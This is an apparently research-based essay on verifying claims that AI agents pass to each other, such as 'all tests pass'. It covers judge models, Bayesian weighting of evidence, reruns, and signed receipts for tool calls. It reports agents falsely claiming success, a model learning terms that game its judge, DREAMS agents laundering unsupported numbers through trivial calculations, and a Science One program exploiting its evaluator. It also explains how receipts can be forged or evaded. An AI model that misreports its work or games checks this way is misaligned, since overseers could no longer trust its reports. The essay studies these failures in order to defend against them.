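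If GPT-5.4's errors fell equally on met and unmet requirements, it would approve about one in ten of the unmet ones. Other models were weaker on the questions a release agent would ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 72.1 on requirements about tool use in coding runs.

The two main types of error were treating partial evidence as complete and adding demands that the requirement did not contain. In an example of the first type, condensed from a real case, an assistant was required not to reveal its confidential instructions. When a user asked for a secret key, the assistant refused but revealed a confidential rule by citing it. The judge approved because the assistant had kept the key secret. A judge making the same error could approve the claim "all tests pass" after seeing only one folder of tests pass.

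How a designer uses the judge also matters. When Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements into one call, every model they tested became less accurate on coding runs, often by more than ten points. Polling one model repeatedly helped up to about three to five votes. The errors that remained were ones it made consistently. The errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding runs, so a vote from a different model should catch more errors than another vote from the same one.

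*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples from systems in which one model rewrites an agent's instructions and another scores the results. A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. It praised the error handling as defensive. In a document-review task, the judge responded to text that looked like evidence. The rewriting model learned to fill the agent's explanations with terms that the judge favoured, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

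Wahi tried to improve a code-quality judge by rewriting its instructions, with little success. Asking for the reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 to 28 of 54 repositories (42.6% to 51.9%), but the original instructions had already matched 25. A model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference scores. The evidence for the reordering is therefore weak, but Wahi's broader advice that a failed check in ordinary code should always overrule a model's approval does not depend on it.

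A judge model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two texts, then swapped the labels identifying who had written each one. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled as an expert's and the other as an unknown author's, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. Some of the other shifts were only a few points, which could be noise with 100 pairs per condition. Neither judge mentioned the labels in its reasons in any condition, and both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. An agent's own commentary can also sway a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting the commentary, with the recorded actions unchanged, raised false approvals by up to 90%.

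A model may also judge an answer correctly but not act on that judgement. Kawada and Kellis asked models in separate trials to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer available. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer still used it in 93% to 100% of cases. A release agent could therefore say that a report is unsupported when asked about it, but still publish the library when asked to decide. Ordinary code can prevent this by making the decision depend on the verdict.

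The benchmark scores show that good judges evaluate the content of evidence about as well as a careful person does. The other experiments show that the evidence's appearance also affects them. If a receiver gets only the word "approved", it has no way to determine whether content or appearance produced the verdict.

### How a false claim becomes a premise

Once the release agent accepts "all tests pass", it might write release notes calling the update "fully tested". A support agent that reads the notes could then tell customers that the payment bug is gone. Its message does not mention a test run, so anyone who checks only that message has no command or exit code to look up. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines propagation as a later agent adopting a false statement as a premise and building a wrong answer on it.

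*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured the loss of checkable detail in financial analysis pipelines. A check at the end of the pipeline reduced the share of surviving errors only slightly, from 60.7% to 58.4%, because earlier agents had turned specific figures into narrative. The probability of an error escaping detection rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at the last. Checking the coding agent's report is therefore likely to be more useful before the release agent summarises it than after.

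*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin of an error and its first symptom. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 90% of the runs from one system, Magentic-One, the record contained contradicting evidence that the agents did not use. The sample includes only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents catch such errors in time.

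*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims, retrieve them later and repeat them to one another, which can look like corroboration. According to Khurana and colleagues, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer facts from institutional sources, but that repeating claims from less credible sources can reverse this preference.

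Small failure rates compound across handoffs. If a pipeline has six handoffs and each independently passes a false claim 5% of the time, the chance that all six are clean is 0.95^6, or 73.5%. At least one false claim gets through in the other 26.5% of runs. At 15% per handoff, that figure would be 62.3%.

Neither the 5% figure nor the independence has been measured, and independence is especially doubtful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents running on the same model tend to share blind spots. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, can also send them all the same false premise.

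Suppose a shared flaw makes all six handoffs fail together in 4% of runs, and each fails independently about 1% of the time in the rest. Each handoff still fails 5% of the time overall. At least one false claim now gets through in only 9.8% of runs, fewer than before. But all six handoffs fail together in slightly more than 4% of runs, compared with one in 64 million if errors were independent.

The second number matters when the handoffs are meant to check the same claim in succession. Six reviewers seem to offer almost perfect protection if their error rates can be multiplied, but very little if they share the same flaw. Kawada and Kellis also found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when it resembles an error they were already likely to make. A failure rate measured with random errors would therefore be too low for a pipeline in which every agent runs on the same model.

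### Labels the sender can write

The coding agent's message might say "source: test service, status: verified". The agent's model can write this label as easily as it writes "all tests pass", so the label is also a self-report, in this case about the source of the test result. The experiments above suggest that the release agent's model may give the label weight anyway.

A source label is more useful if the receiver's own program adds it, because the sender then cannot choose it. Chat formats do this to some extent by putting tool output in a separate part of the model's input. But such a label identifies only the last place the text came from. In a hypothetical example from Bronder, an agent concludes, without checking, that a customer has an enterprise plan, and saves the conclusion to its memory. Four days later, a new session looks up the customer and receives the note as a tool result,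 with a record number and a timestamp. The label "tool result" is accurate, but it doesn't show that the claim was never checked.

Typed fields help in a different way. A typed field is a named slot that accepts one kind of value. A test report might have fields for the hash of the tested code, the command, the exit code, and the numbers of tests that passed, failed or did not run. Without a signature or an independent record, the coding agent can still invent every value. The release agent's software can nevertheless

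- reject a report that leaves a field empty;
- compare the hash with that of the code it is about to publish;
- check that the three counts add up to the size of the suite;
- keep a "self-reported" status attached when it passes the claim on.

The field for tests that did not run also lets an honest agent report a gap, which the fixed answer formats in Guo and colleagues' tasks did not allow.

These benefits depend on ordinary code reading the fields. A model that reads them as text may accept the claim more readily. In Bronder's third study, the JSON was well formed in all 60 trials in which Claude Opus 5 adopted the wrong code. Code that reads the fields can still check only what the sender included. Eight of the ten repair announcements that Lei and Lei examined named both a file and a protective pattern, which was enough for a script to look for the repair. All four that failed the check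 were among those eight.

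## What each kind of evidence can establish

Labels and layout can sway a receiving model, so pipeline designers need a way to rank evidence that doesn't depend on how it looks. Under probability theory, evidence is stronger the less likely it is to appear when the claim is false. A sentence that the coding agent would write whether or not the tests passed is no evidence that they passed, however official it sounds.

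### The value of a report that the tests passed

Let T mean that the tests passed and R that the coding agent reports a pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability of T once the report has arrived:

P(T | R) = P(R | T) × P(T) / [P(R | T) × P(T) + P(R | not T) × P(not T)]

Suppose 70% of the agent's test runs pass and the agent always reports a real pass. If it also reports a pass after half of its failures, 100 runs produce on average 70 true reports of a pass and 15 false ones, so a reported pass is real with probability 70/85, or 82%. If it reports a pass after only 5% of its failures, the average number of false reports falls to 1.5 and the probability rises to 98%.

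The release agent could have assumed a 70% chance that the tests passed without reading any message, so the first sender's report adds only 12 points. If the agent acted on such reports, more than one release in six would contain code that fails its tests, compared with about one in 48 for the second sender. If 70% of runs passed, the false-report rates that Sediqin and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench would make a report from Claude Opus 5.5 true about 90% of the time and one from GPT-5.6 Sol true about 79% of the time.

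The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(R | T) / P(R | not T). That ratio is 2 for the first sender and 20 for the second. An agent that reports a pass whatever happens has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

An attachment helps only if false claims would often arrive without it. Suppose the first sender attaches test output to every true report and attaches fake output to four out of five false ones. After a failure, the chance of receiving a false claim is 50%, and the chance of receiving one with output is 40%. The output therefore raises the release agent's belief that the tests passed only from 82% to 85%. If a separate test service wrongly records a pass for one failing run in a thousand, its record raises that belief above 99.9%. If the service also issues a record for every pass, the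 release agent can infer from a missing record that the tests failed or never ran.

### Seven messages about one test run

The coding agent could support its claim in at least seven ways.

| What it sends | What this establishes | How it can mislead | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "verified" | Only that the agent makes the claim | The agent ran nothing or ignored a failure | None, as there is nothing to check |
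| Pasted test output | What the agent presents as the result | The model invented or trimmed the text | Seconds to look for contradictions |
| Exact command, exit code and commit | Which run the agent says it made | The model invented the exit code | Seconds for the command and commit; a rerun for the exit code |
| Hash of the tested files | Which files the claim is about | Those files fail the tests | Usually under a second |
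| Measurement with method, inputs and tolerance | A result precise enough for a rerun to contradict | Invented values or a tolerance that is too wide | One or more repeats of the measurement |
| Independent record | That a party outside the agent's control observed the result | Someone compromised the recorder, or the agent weakened the tests | A signature check, plus the cost of running the recorder |
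| Everything needed for a rerun | Whether the code passes for the receiver now | Weak tests or a different environment | A full run of the suite |

The coding agent's model can write everything in the first three rows itself. The extra detail can still expose overstatement, and it allows quick lookups. *VeeReview* (2026) studied pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. Of 77 generated statements that a change added no test, 21 were contradicted by a test file in the same change. Comparing the statement with the list of changed files was enough to find the conflict.

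A measurement tests a specific claim. *Below the Stopwatch* (2026) ran and traced code to check agents' claims that they had made it faster. Claims that came with a benchmark held up more often than claims backed only by reasoning. Preparing the checks cost about $0.37 per pull request, and an agent wrote a usable test workload for 91 of the first 150. The traces also caught errors that timing alone would miss. One change to a project called iPhotron did make it faster, but the trace did not support the reason the agent gave. The measurement was therefore good evidence of the speedup but poor evidence for the agent's explanation.

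Whether evidence is worth sending depends partly on how much effort it would take to repeat the work instead. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) makes this a criterion for research agents, whose evidence should let a person verify a result faster than redoing it. An independent record of a three-hour test suite easily meets this criterion, since verifying a signature takes milliseconds. But somebody has to operate the service that ran the suite, and the release agent has to trust that service. Signed receipts for individual tool calls extend the same arrangement to other actions.

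Rerunning the tests requires the least trust, but it shows only that the code passes now, not that the coding agent ran the tests earlier. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) draws this distinction for cryptographic proofs about language models: proving that a computation can be replayed is not evidence that the original run took place. The current result is more useful for deciding whether to ship, but someone deciding whether to rely on the coding agent's next report would also want to know whether the earlier run happened.

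### What a hash leaves open

Suppose the coding agent invents a test report, saves it to a file and sends the file with its hash. The release agent computes the hash again and gets a match, because both agents hashed the same file. The match rules out later changes to the file but not false contents.

More elaborate schemes have the same limit. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a way to check a language model's computation. The provider first commits to a transcript, much as it would by publishing a hash. A dishonest provider can still commit to a transcript from the wrong model, because the commitment only prevents it from switching transcripts after it learns which parts the verifier will inspect.

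A hash of the code alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim "the tests passed", because failing code is as easy to hash as passing code. The hash becomes useful when a test service includes it in the record of a pass, because it identifies the version that passed.

The hash also has to cover everything that affected the result. A Git commit identifier is a hash of the committed files and their history, so it doesn't cover edits the agent never committed, packages the test downloaded, or the machine's settings. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran archived tests of agents' code and found that a matching patch and commit did not guarantee a matching verdict. A fuller record would add hashes of the test files and the container image (the packaged software environment in which the tests ran).

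### When a rerun gives a different result

A test is flaky if it both passes and fails on the same version of the code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of continuous software development, lists common causes: outside services, assertions that depend on the time, concurrent operations that finish in an unpredictable order, and randomly generated data. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random values, removes only the last cause.

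The benchmark excludes any test that gave mixed results across three runs of its suite. This finds tests that fail often but misses many that fail occasionally. A test that fails one time in ten passes all three runs with probability 0.9³, or 73%.

Pasted output rarely shows whether a failure was flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 end-to-end tests that had passed and failed on the same commit. The test code and the log were enough to identify the cause for 42% of them, and the rest needed further evidence from running the tests. The problem may grow as agents write more of the tests. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automated scan flagged non-deterministic behaviour, which can indicate flakiness but does not confirm it, in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones.

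A changed environment causes a different kind of disagreement. Ding and colleagues took 1,929 archived verdicts from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself and uses test results to choose between versions. They ran each case six times, three of them with very little processing power. In only two cases did repeated runs under normal conditions disagree with each other. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six runs disagreed with the archive:

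- In seven, someone had since revised the list of required tests.
- In nine, the tests needed a web address that the isolated rerun could not reach.
- In the other seven, the researchers never found the cause, and the disagreement disappeared on a second machine.

Repeating the test in one environment would not have exposed any of the 23, because every repeat gave the same result. Rebuilding the container images changed another 16 verdicts. The reruns took little compute, at 68.55 container-hours for 11,574 runs, or about 21 seconds each, but these were short benchmark tests, not a company's full regression suite.

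Correct code can also fail a rerun. Ding and colleagues tested 15 previously accepted patches on a smaller set of tasks, chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, in an environment that contained only the packages the reference solution needed. Six patches failed, and all six passed once the researchers added the missing packages. If the payments fix needs a newer version of a package, a release agent that tests offline with the old version would also reject it.

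Language models vary more from run to run than test suites do. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to make the model always choose its most likely next token. In one temperature 0 configuration, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes a request can change one early token, and the agent may then take a different approach to the whole task.

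If a new version of a coding agent solves 24% of issues and the old version solves 22%, a single run of each is almost no evidence of improvement. A usable report would give the number of runs, the mean and the spread.

### Replacing equality with a tolerance

An exit code and the number of tests that passed should match exactly from run to run. A running time or a benchmark score will differ slightly, so the receiver needs to decide in advance how much difference to accept.

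Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, use a margin that adapts to the noise. They run the scoring program five times, compute the mean s̄ and the standard deviation σ, and accept a reported score if its relative difference from the rerun is at most

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

Suppose the coding agent reports that a payment now takes 180 milliseconds. If the release agent's five runs average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 1, the margin is 3 milliseconds (1.5%) and the claim fails. With a standard deviation of 8, the margin would be 24 milliseconds (12%) and the claim would pass. The receiver should therefore estimate the noise from its own runs, because a sender that chooses the margin can make it wide enough for any claim to pass.

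A sender could exploit the margin, because differences inside it go unchecked. Among 13 mismatched values that Meng and colleagues found in papers written by AI systems, nine were within 5% of the reported number. Each of these differences could have been chance, but they consistently made the reported result look better than the rerun, and random differences should go in both directions. Some may have come from a task whose score depends on machine speed, where a rerun on slower hardware would also score worse. A release agent that logs the direction of each difference could detect such a pattern over many reports.

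The researchers gave up on comparing scores for that speed-dependent task across machines and left the task out of their main comparison. The release agent has a better option for timing claims because it can run the old and new versions on the same machine and compare the two.

Whether a verifier can require an exact match to a model's output or must allow some tolerance depends on how much the provider discloses. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier recomputes the output with the stated model, settings and seed, scores how well each token fits, and applies a statistical test. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that exact prediction is possible on several generations of Nvidia hardware, but the provider must also report the hardware, the software and how it batched requests. The check is then pass or fail, with no tolerance that could hide a deviation.

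### Science One: tracing the numbers in a research paper

A research paper contains hundreds of claims, more than most reviewers have time to check by hand. Google's Science One, which the technical paper calls ScientistOne, is an experimental system of agents that runs computational experiments and writes papers about them. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes the system's governing rule, Chain-of-Evidence, which requires that every claim have a recorded chain of evidence and that the chain support the claim.

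To apply this rule, the system first has a solver agent write programs and a fixed evaluator score them, and it keeps the raw scores in a read-only record. Before any prose is written, a model drafts an outline that tags each factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log, a score or a reference. Ordinary code checks that the sources exist and that the main score is correct. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and another model call rewrites or removes the claims that failed.

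Writing the full text can introduce new errors, so a verifier checks the draft again. It compares each number with the tagged log entry and descriptions of methods with the log, and it uses a model to judge whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. A draft with unresolved serious violations does not become the final paper.

Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched their log lines. Most of the 12 mismatches were parsing mistakes, such as treating the "80GB" in a GPU description as a result. Meng and colleagues found at most four genuine errors. The check accepted differences of up to 5%, which is loose for numbers copied from a log.

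They also built an audit that works on any system's papers, and applied it to Science One and four other systems, all using the same language model. The audit reran the submitted code to reproduce the main score, searched scholarly databases for every reference, and had a panel of model judges compare the described method with the code.

| System | Main score reproduced | Method matched code | References that do not exist |
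|---|---|---|---|
| Science One | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 337 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 42 of 201 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 21 of 222 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 159 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 196 |

Some scores failed for reasons other than fabrication. In one AI Scientist-v2 paper, the submitted program scored 22.79 but the text reported 25.39, a real result from a different experiment in the same run. Searching the logs for the reported number would not have caught this mismatch, but attaching a hash of the program to each score would have. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed because the submissions lacked helper files they needed, so their failed reruns show that the submissions were incomplete but do not establish that the scores were false.

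A fourth check looked for programs that broke the rules of the task, but the audit missed a known case in Science One's own work. One program raised its score by rearranging the values in a table, without solving the problem. The evaluator counted rows and characters but did not check that values stayed in their columns, so a rerun reproduced the score. Only one of five judges objected, and the official count of violations for Science One remained zero. Meng and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. They also say they did not estimate how many failures the audit missed overall.

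Science One had only one mismatch between method and code. A paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. In Google's public summary, Meng and Pfister use the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems wrote, although the paper they are summarizing attributes it to Google's own system.

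### DREAMS: checking values before agents use them

The University of Michigan's DREAMS applies its checks during the work, before a wrong value can affect later steps. Its agents run simulations to compute material properties from quantum mechanics, and one study can involve hundreds of tool calls. According to the project page *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, an early version without such checks invented results, did arithmetic in the model instead of with a tool, reported success after a tool had refused, and reused values that were no longer valid.

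*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores every tool result in an append-only registry, together with the tool's name, its inputs, the agent's stated reasons and a unique identifier. Experts list the most important settings. To use a value for one of these, an agent must supply the value and the identifier of its source. Ordinary code then confirms that the source exists and that its value matches the one supplied. Model judges assess whether each setting is reasonable and whether the settings fit together, and the tool runs only after these checks. Every number in the final report must also cite a registry entry, which a judge traces back through all the calls that contributed to it.

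Checking that a source exists and that its value matches the reported number is not enough, because an agent can create a real source for an unsupported number. In one early run, an agent passed such a number through the calculation x + 0, and the result entered the registry as a genuine tool output. In a later version, a test of the energy cutoff, an accuracy setting, failed to settle on a value between 40 and 80 units, so the tool gave no recommendation. The agent tried to register 80 anyway by submitting the expression x₀ and then x₀ × 1.0, but a judge rejected both. A longer test eventually supported 95 units.

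A coding agent could do the same by running a command that just prints "214 tests passed". Those words would appear in the tool log as genuine output, so the record has to include the command as well as the output, and something has to check that the command ran the tests.

Wang and colleagues compared DREAMS with and without these checks on a difficult problem, how carbon monoxide binds to platinum. Without the checks, the final answer was within 0.2% of a human expert's, although only 81% of the essential steps had succeeded. Some tests had not converged, the agent had picked settings that seemed reasonable, and the resulting errors partly cancelled out. With the checks, every essential step succeeded and the error was 0.1%. Both runs would have passed if only their final numbers had been compared with the expert's, so a correct answer was weak evidence that the work behind it was sound.

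The checks raised total token use on this problem from 1.8 million to 23.9 million. On a simpler task, both versions were equally accurate, but the checked one used nine times as many tokens. The researchers suggest turning off some layers for exploratory work and using all of them for results that others will rely on.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 145 cases, 62 sound and 83 with a planted defect. Claude Opus 4.8, the model they use in practice, missed five of the defects and objected to two of the sound cases. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 16, close to that of the sender with a 5% false-report rate. The real figure is probably lower, since they tuned the judges' rules on these cases.

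DREAMS lets the work continue if a technical fault stops one of the checks from running. That may suit a long simulation, but a release agent should refuse to ship in the same situation, because otherwise a coding agent able to crash the checker could bypass it.

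## Signed receipts for tool calls

The registry in DREAMS works because the code that records a value and the code that checks it belong to one system. The release agent receives messages from a separate program and has no registry to consult. A receipt is a signed record of one tool call, issued by something other than the coding agent's model. It serves as a registry entry that the coding agent can attach to its message. How far the release agent can trust a receipt depends on who signs it, since any signer can sign a false record.

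### How a receipt is made and checked

Suppose the coding agent's model writes a tool call for the full test suite. The runtime, the ordinary code around the model, runs the command and collects the output. Before returning the output to the model, it writes a record with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. It signs the record with a key the model has no access to, so the model can write text that looks like a receipt but cannot compute a matching signature.

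When the model later writes "all 214 tests pass", a checker looks for the receipt of the test run. Without a receipt, nothing supports the claim that the tests ran. The checker also needs the test result, which it cannot recover from the hash in the receipt. The coding agent therefore has to send the output as well, and the checker confirms that its hash matches the one in the receipt.

A failed tool call can also leave a receipt. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, describes a receipt system for MCP that separates four outcomes: the tool returned normally, the tool reported an error, the server rejected the call before running it, or the server crashed midway. Only a normal return can support a claim of success, and it isn't enough to show that tests passed, because a shell tool may return normally even when the test suite fails. The checker still has to read the exit code or the output.

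A genuine receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. The coding agent might run one folder of tests, which passes, and then the full suite, which fails, and attach the first receipt to the sentence "all tests pass". Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tested defences against swaps of this kind, using agents that answer questions from documents. Their receipts store the exact position of the claim in the agent's recorded output and compute one hash over everything that belongs together:

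joint hash = SHA-256(event log ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ run)

The symbol ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end, most of which are hashes. If somebody moves the receipt to another claim or another run, the recomputed hash no longer matches. The scheme detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. For swaps that moved evidence to a different claim, storing a citation beside a separate log detected only 18%. Giving the citation and the log the same run number raised this to 23%, while the joint hash detected 99%.

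Binding a claim to its evidence does not test whether the evidence supports it. The simplest support test that Hu and colleagues tried accepts a claim if its text, or at least half of its words, appears in the evidence. It therefore accepts the claim "all tests pass" when the output line is "Not all tests pass". This rule accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims in a small hand-picked set. A stricter rule, which also checks for contradictions and for numbers and names that don't match, accepted none of those 11 but accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims in a larger test.

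Hu and colleagues assume that whoever records the events is honest. Three parties could record and sign the events, and who could cheat depends on which one does it. In the table, the operator is the person or company that runs the agent.

| Signer | What it sees for itself | Who could forge a receipt | Who could withhold one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | The tool call and its output | The operator, or any program that obtains the key | The operator |
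| The service that received the call | The request that arrived and its own answer | The service, or anyone who steals its key | The service |
| The issuer at the model's API | The text sent to the model and the model's reply | The issuer | The issuer, or the operator, who receives the attestations |

With any of these signers, an agent that acts through a channel the signer does not watch leaves no receipt.

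### NabaOS: the runtime signs

NabaOS, published in March 2026, puts the signing key in the agent's runtime. Each receipt has an identifier, hashes, the number of results the tool returned, and a list of key facts from the output. The runtime protects the receipt with HMAC, a common message authentication code.

The checker also needs to know which statements a receipt ought to support. NabaOS takes its categories from Nyaya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies knowledge by how a person came to have it. The system instructs the model to label each claim in its reply with a source:

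- direct tool output, such as "214 tests passed";
- inference, such as "so the payment bug is fixed";
- outside testimony, such as a statement from the library's documentation;
- absence, such as "the scan found no errors";
- opinion with no source, such as "the code is easier to read now".

These labels let the checker treat a reasonable inference as an inference. A system that had only the labels "verified" and "unverified" would have to either reject the inference for lack of a receipt or present it as something the tool reported.

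The checker then compares the labelled claims with the receipts and gives the whole reply a trust level. The operator decides what each level triggers. A trading agent might block any reply that contradicts a receipt, while a general assistant might only show a warning.

To test the system, its developers built 1,800 synthetic scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. They planted six types of error in the agents' replies, for example by changing a name or replacing a list of results with "no results found".

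| Planted error | What exposes it | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | No receipt has the cited identifier | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | The receipt counts at least one result | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | The receipt lists a different value | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | The receipt gives a different count | 87.6% |
| Inference stated as fact | The model's own label and the facts in the receipt | 82.3% |
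| Invented source | No receipt, or a fresh attempt to fetch the page | 78.4% |

In scenarios without a planted error, NabaOS raised a false alarm 4% of the time. Its check added about 12 milliseconds per reply. A classifier that looked only at features of the reply detected 68% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers detected 45%, with a false alarm rate of 12%.

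The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the six types are equally frequent, so the overall rate should be their average, 87%. A separate breakdown of the same scenarios by language does average 91%, so the two breakdowns disagree. The rival methods' figures have the same problem. For example, simple pattern matching scores 35% overall but averages 24.5% over the six types, so the discrepancies do not consistently favour NabaOS. For NabaOS, 87% is the safer figure to use.

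The abstract also compares NabaOS with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs. It reports "94.2% coverage" for NabaOS, but that figure is its rate for invented tool calls alone, the best of its six rates.

Even the 94.2% is odd, because looking up an identifier is exact and should catch every reply that cites a nonexistent receipt. The misses probably arise earlier, when the checker has to recognise that a sentence reports a tool call. That step depends partly on the model's labels, which Claude supplied as instructed 92% of the time and open models 85%. The developers acknowledge that a model could defeat that part of the check by labelling every inference as tool output.

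The planted errors are also easier to find than many real ones, because most were designed to contradict a field in a receipt. A receipt would not expose a true but misleading report, such as GPT-5.6-terra's statement about compiling every module.

The receipt itself has a smaller flaw. According to the text, the HMAC tag covers the result count, but the printed formula leaves the count out. If the software follows the formula, anyone able to edit stored receipts could change a count without invalidating the tag. The model cannot edit stored receipts, so the risk comes from other programs and insiders. Adding the count to the formula would remove this risk.

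The shared key is a more basic limit. Another company's release agent would need the key to check the tag, and that company could then use the key to forge receipts. NabaOS receipts are therefore useful mainly inside one organisation, where they can catch a model's mistakes and fabrications. They do not protect against the operator, who controls the runtime.

### Moving the key out of the agent's process

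Maxwell lets outsiders check the receipts and moves the key further from the agent. A proxy runs as a separate process between the agent and its tool servers, records each call and signs the record with a private key. It also removes signing secrets from the settings it passes to the tool servers, which might otherwise leak them.

A coding agent can run commands, so keeping the key out of the model's input is not enough. If the key is in a file and the proxy runs under the same user account as the agent, one command can print it. Maxwell therefore requires a separate account or container when untrusted code runs on the machine. The proxy can also issue receipts only for calls that pass through it. Many coding agents have a built-in shell, and a test suite run there would leave no receipt.

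A separate program compares the agent's reply with the receipts. A small language classifier looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and ordinary code then searches the receipts for a successful call with the same kind of action and the same target. On 250 prepared examples, the program caught 97% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10% of sound replies. On 60 replies from agents connected to live tool servers, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 sound replies, or 38%.

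That false-alarm rate would be a burden in practice. If one reply in ten contained an unsupported claim, 100 replies would produce about 10 correct warnings and 34 false ones. Maxwell accepts this because a false warning only makes the agent try once more, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt later work.

In Maxwell's test, the classifier caught 25 unsupported claims with or without the receipts, but the receipts cut the number of sound replies it flagged from 24 to 13. Six of those 13 false alarms involved tools whose names the program did not recognise. The other seven were honest reports of the form "attempted X, but failed". A release agent needs those reports, and sending them back for correction could push the coding agent towards leaving the failure out.

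The proxy still belongs to the operator, who can sign whatever they like. The proxy also records what a tool server returned, so a false report of success still gets a valid receipt.

### Notarized Agents: the called service signs

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that neither the agent nor its operator should write the record. In commerce and law, people have long relied on a witness who was present but independent of the parties, such as a notary. An outside service that an agent calls is in the same position.

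Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent's owner issues it an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token is signed, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service.
3. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the time, and a status of success, error or denied.
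4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and publishes it in a shared public log.
5. The owner later retrieves the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, creating one took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. These times exclude the delay of sending the receipt to a real log.

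If the coding agent sent its code to a hosted test service, that service could sign the result, and neither the agent nor its operator could forge the signature. But when the agent runs the tests in its own workspace, no outside party can vouch for the result. Signed receipts are therefore better suited to actions that reach outside the workspace, such as pushing code, sending an email or making a payment.

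Sello also suits the owner's later audit better than another agent's immediate decision. The release agent can check who signed a receipt, but it cannot read the contents without the owner's private key. The service may publish the receipt after it has answered the call, so the receipt may not be there when the release agent looks. The status describes the call, so a test service could record "success" for a completed run in which half the tests failed. To include the test results, the service would need to add its own field, which the format allows.

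The service itself can still forge a receipt, alone or together with the operator. Figuera argues that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt may lack the expected receipts from the others. A dishonest service can also sign an old event again. Sello treats two receipts as one event if their signing key, token, action, hashes and time to the second all match. However, the service enters the time itself, so it can evade this rule by changing it.

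Withholding is easier, because a service can decline to issue a receipt and an agent can work where no participating service observes it. The owner's record is then empty, just as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that selected services could send regular signals during a session to make gaps noticeable, but has not built this.

The main obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero but thinks this might change with regulation or with payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts.

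Figuera also compared Sello with seven other receipt systems and marked all seven as lacking a signature from the called service. This is correct for six of them, where the signer is the agent, its platform, or a proxy or gateway that the operator normally controls. The seventh, Signet, seems to be misclassified, because Figuera also writes that it has let MCP servers sign their responses with their own keys since version 0.4. Sello's combination of service signatures, encryption to the owner and a public log may still be new.

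### Fifty-three receipts from one website

*How Do You Keep Agents From Lying?* describes a web developer's one-day experiment with a simpler form of service signing. It is an undated personal account on a company website, and nobody else appears to have checked it. The developer sent 78 agents to find a JSON-reformatting tool on the site and made the tool harder to find each round. Each agent had to return the site's response as proof that the site had done the work.

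The site attached an HMAC tag, computed over the data and the time, to every successful response. Anyone could submit a response with its time and tag to a public page to check whether they were genuine. This let outsiders check a receipt without holding the shared key, but they had to trust the site's answer and could not check receipts if the page went offline.

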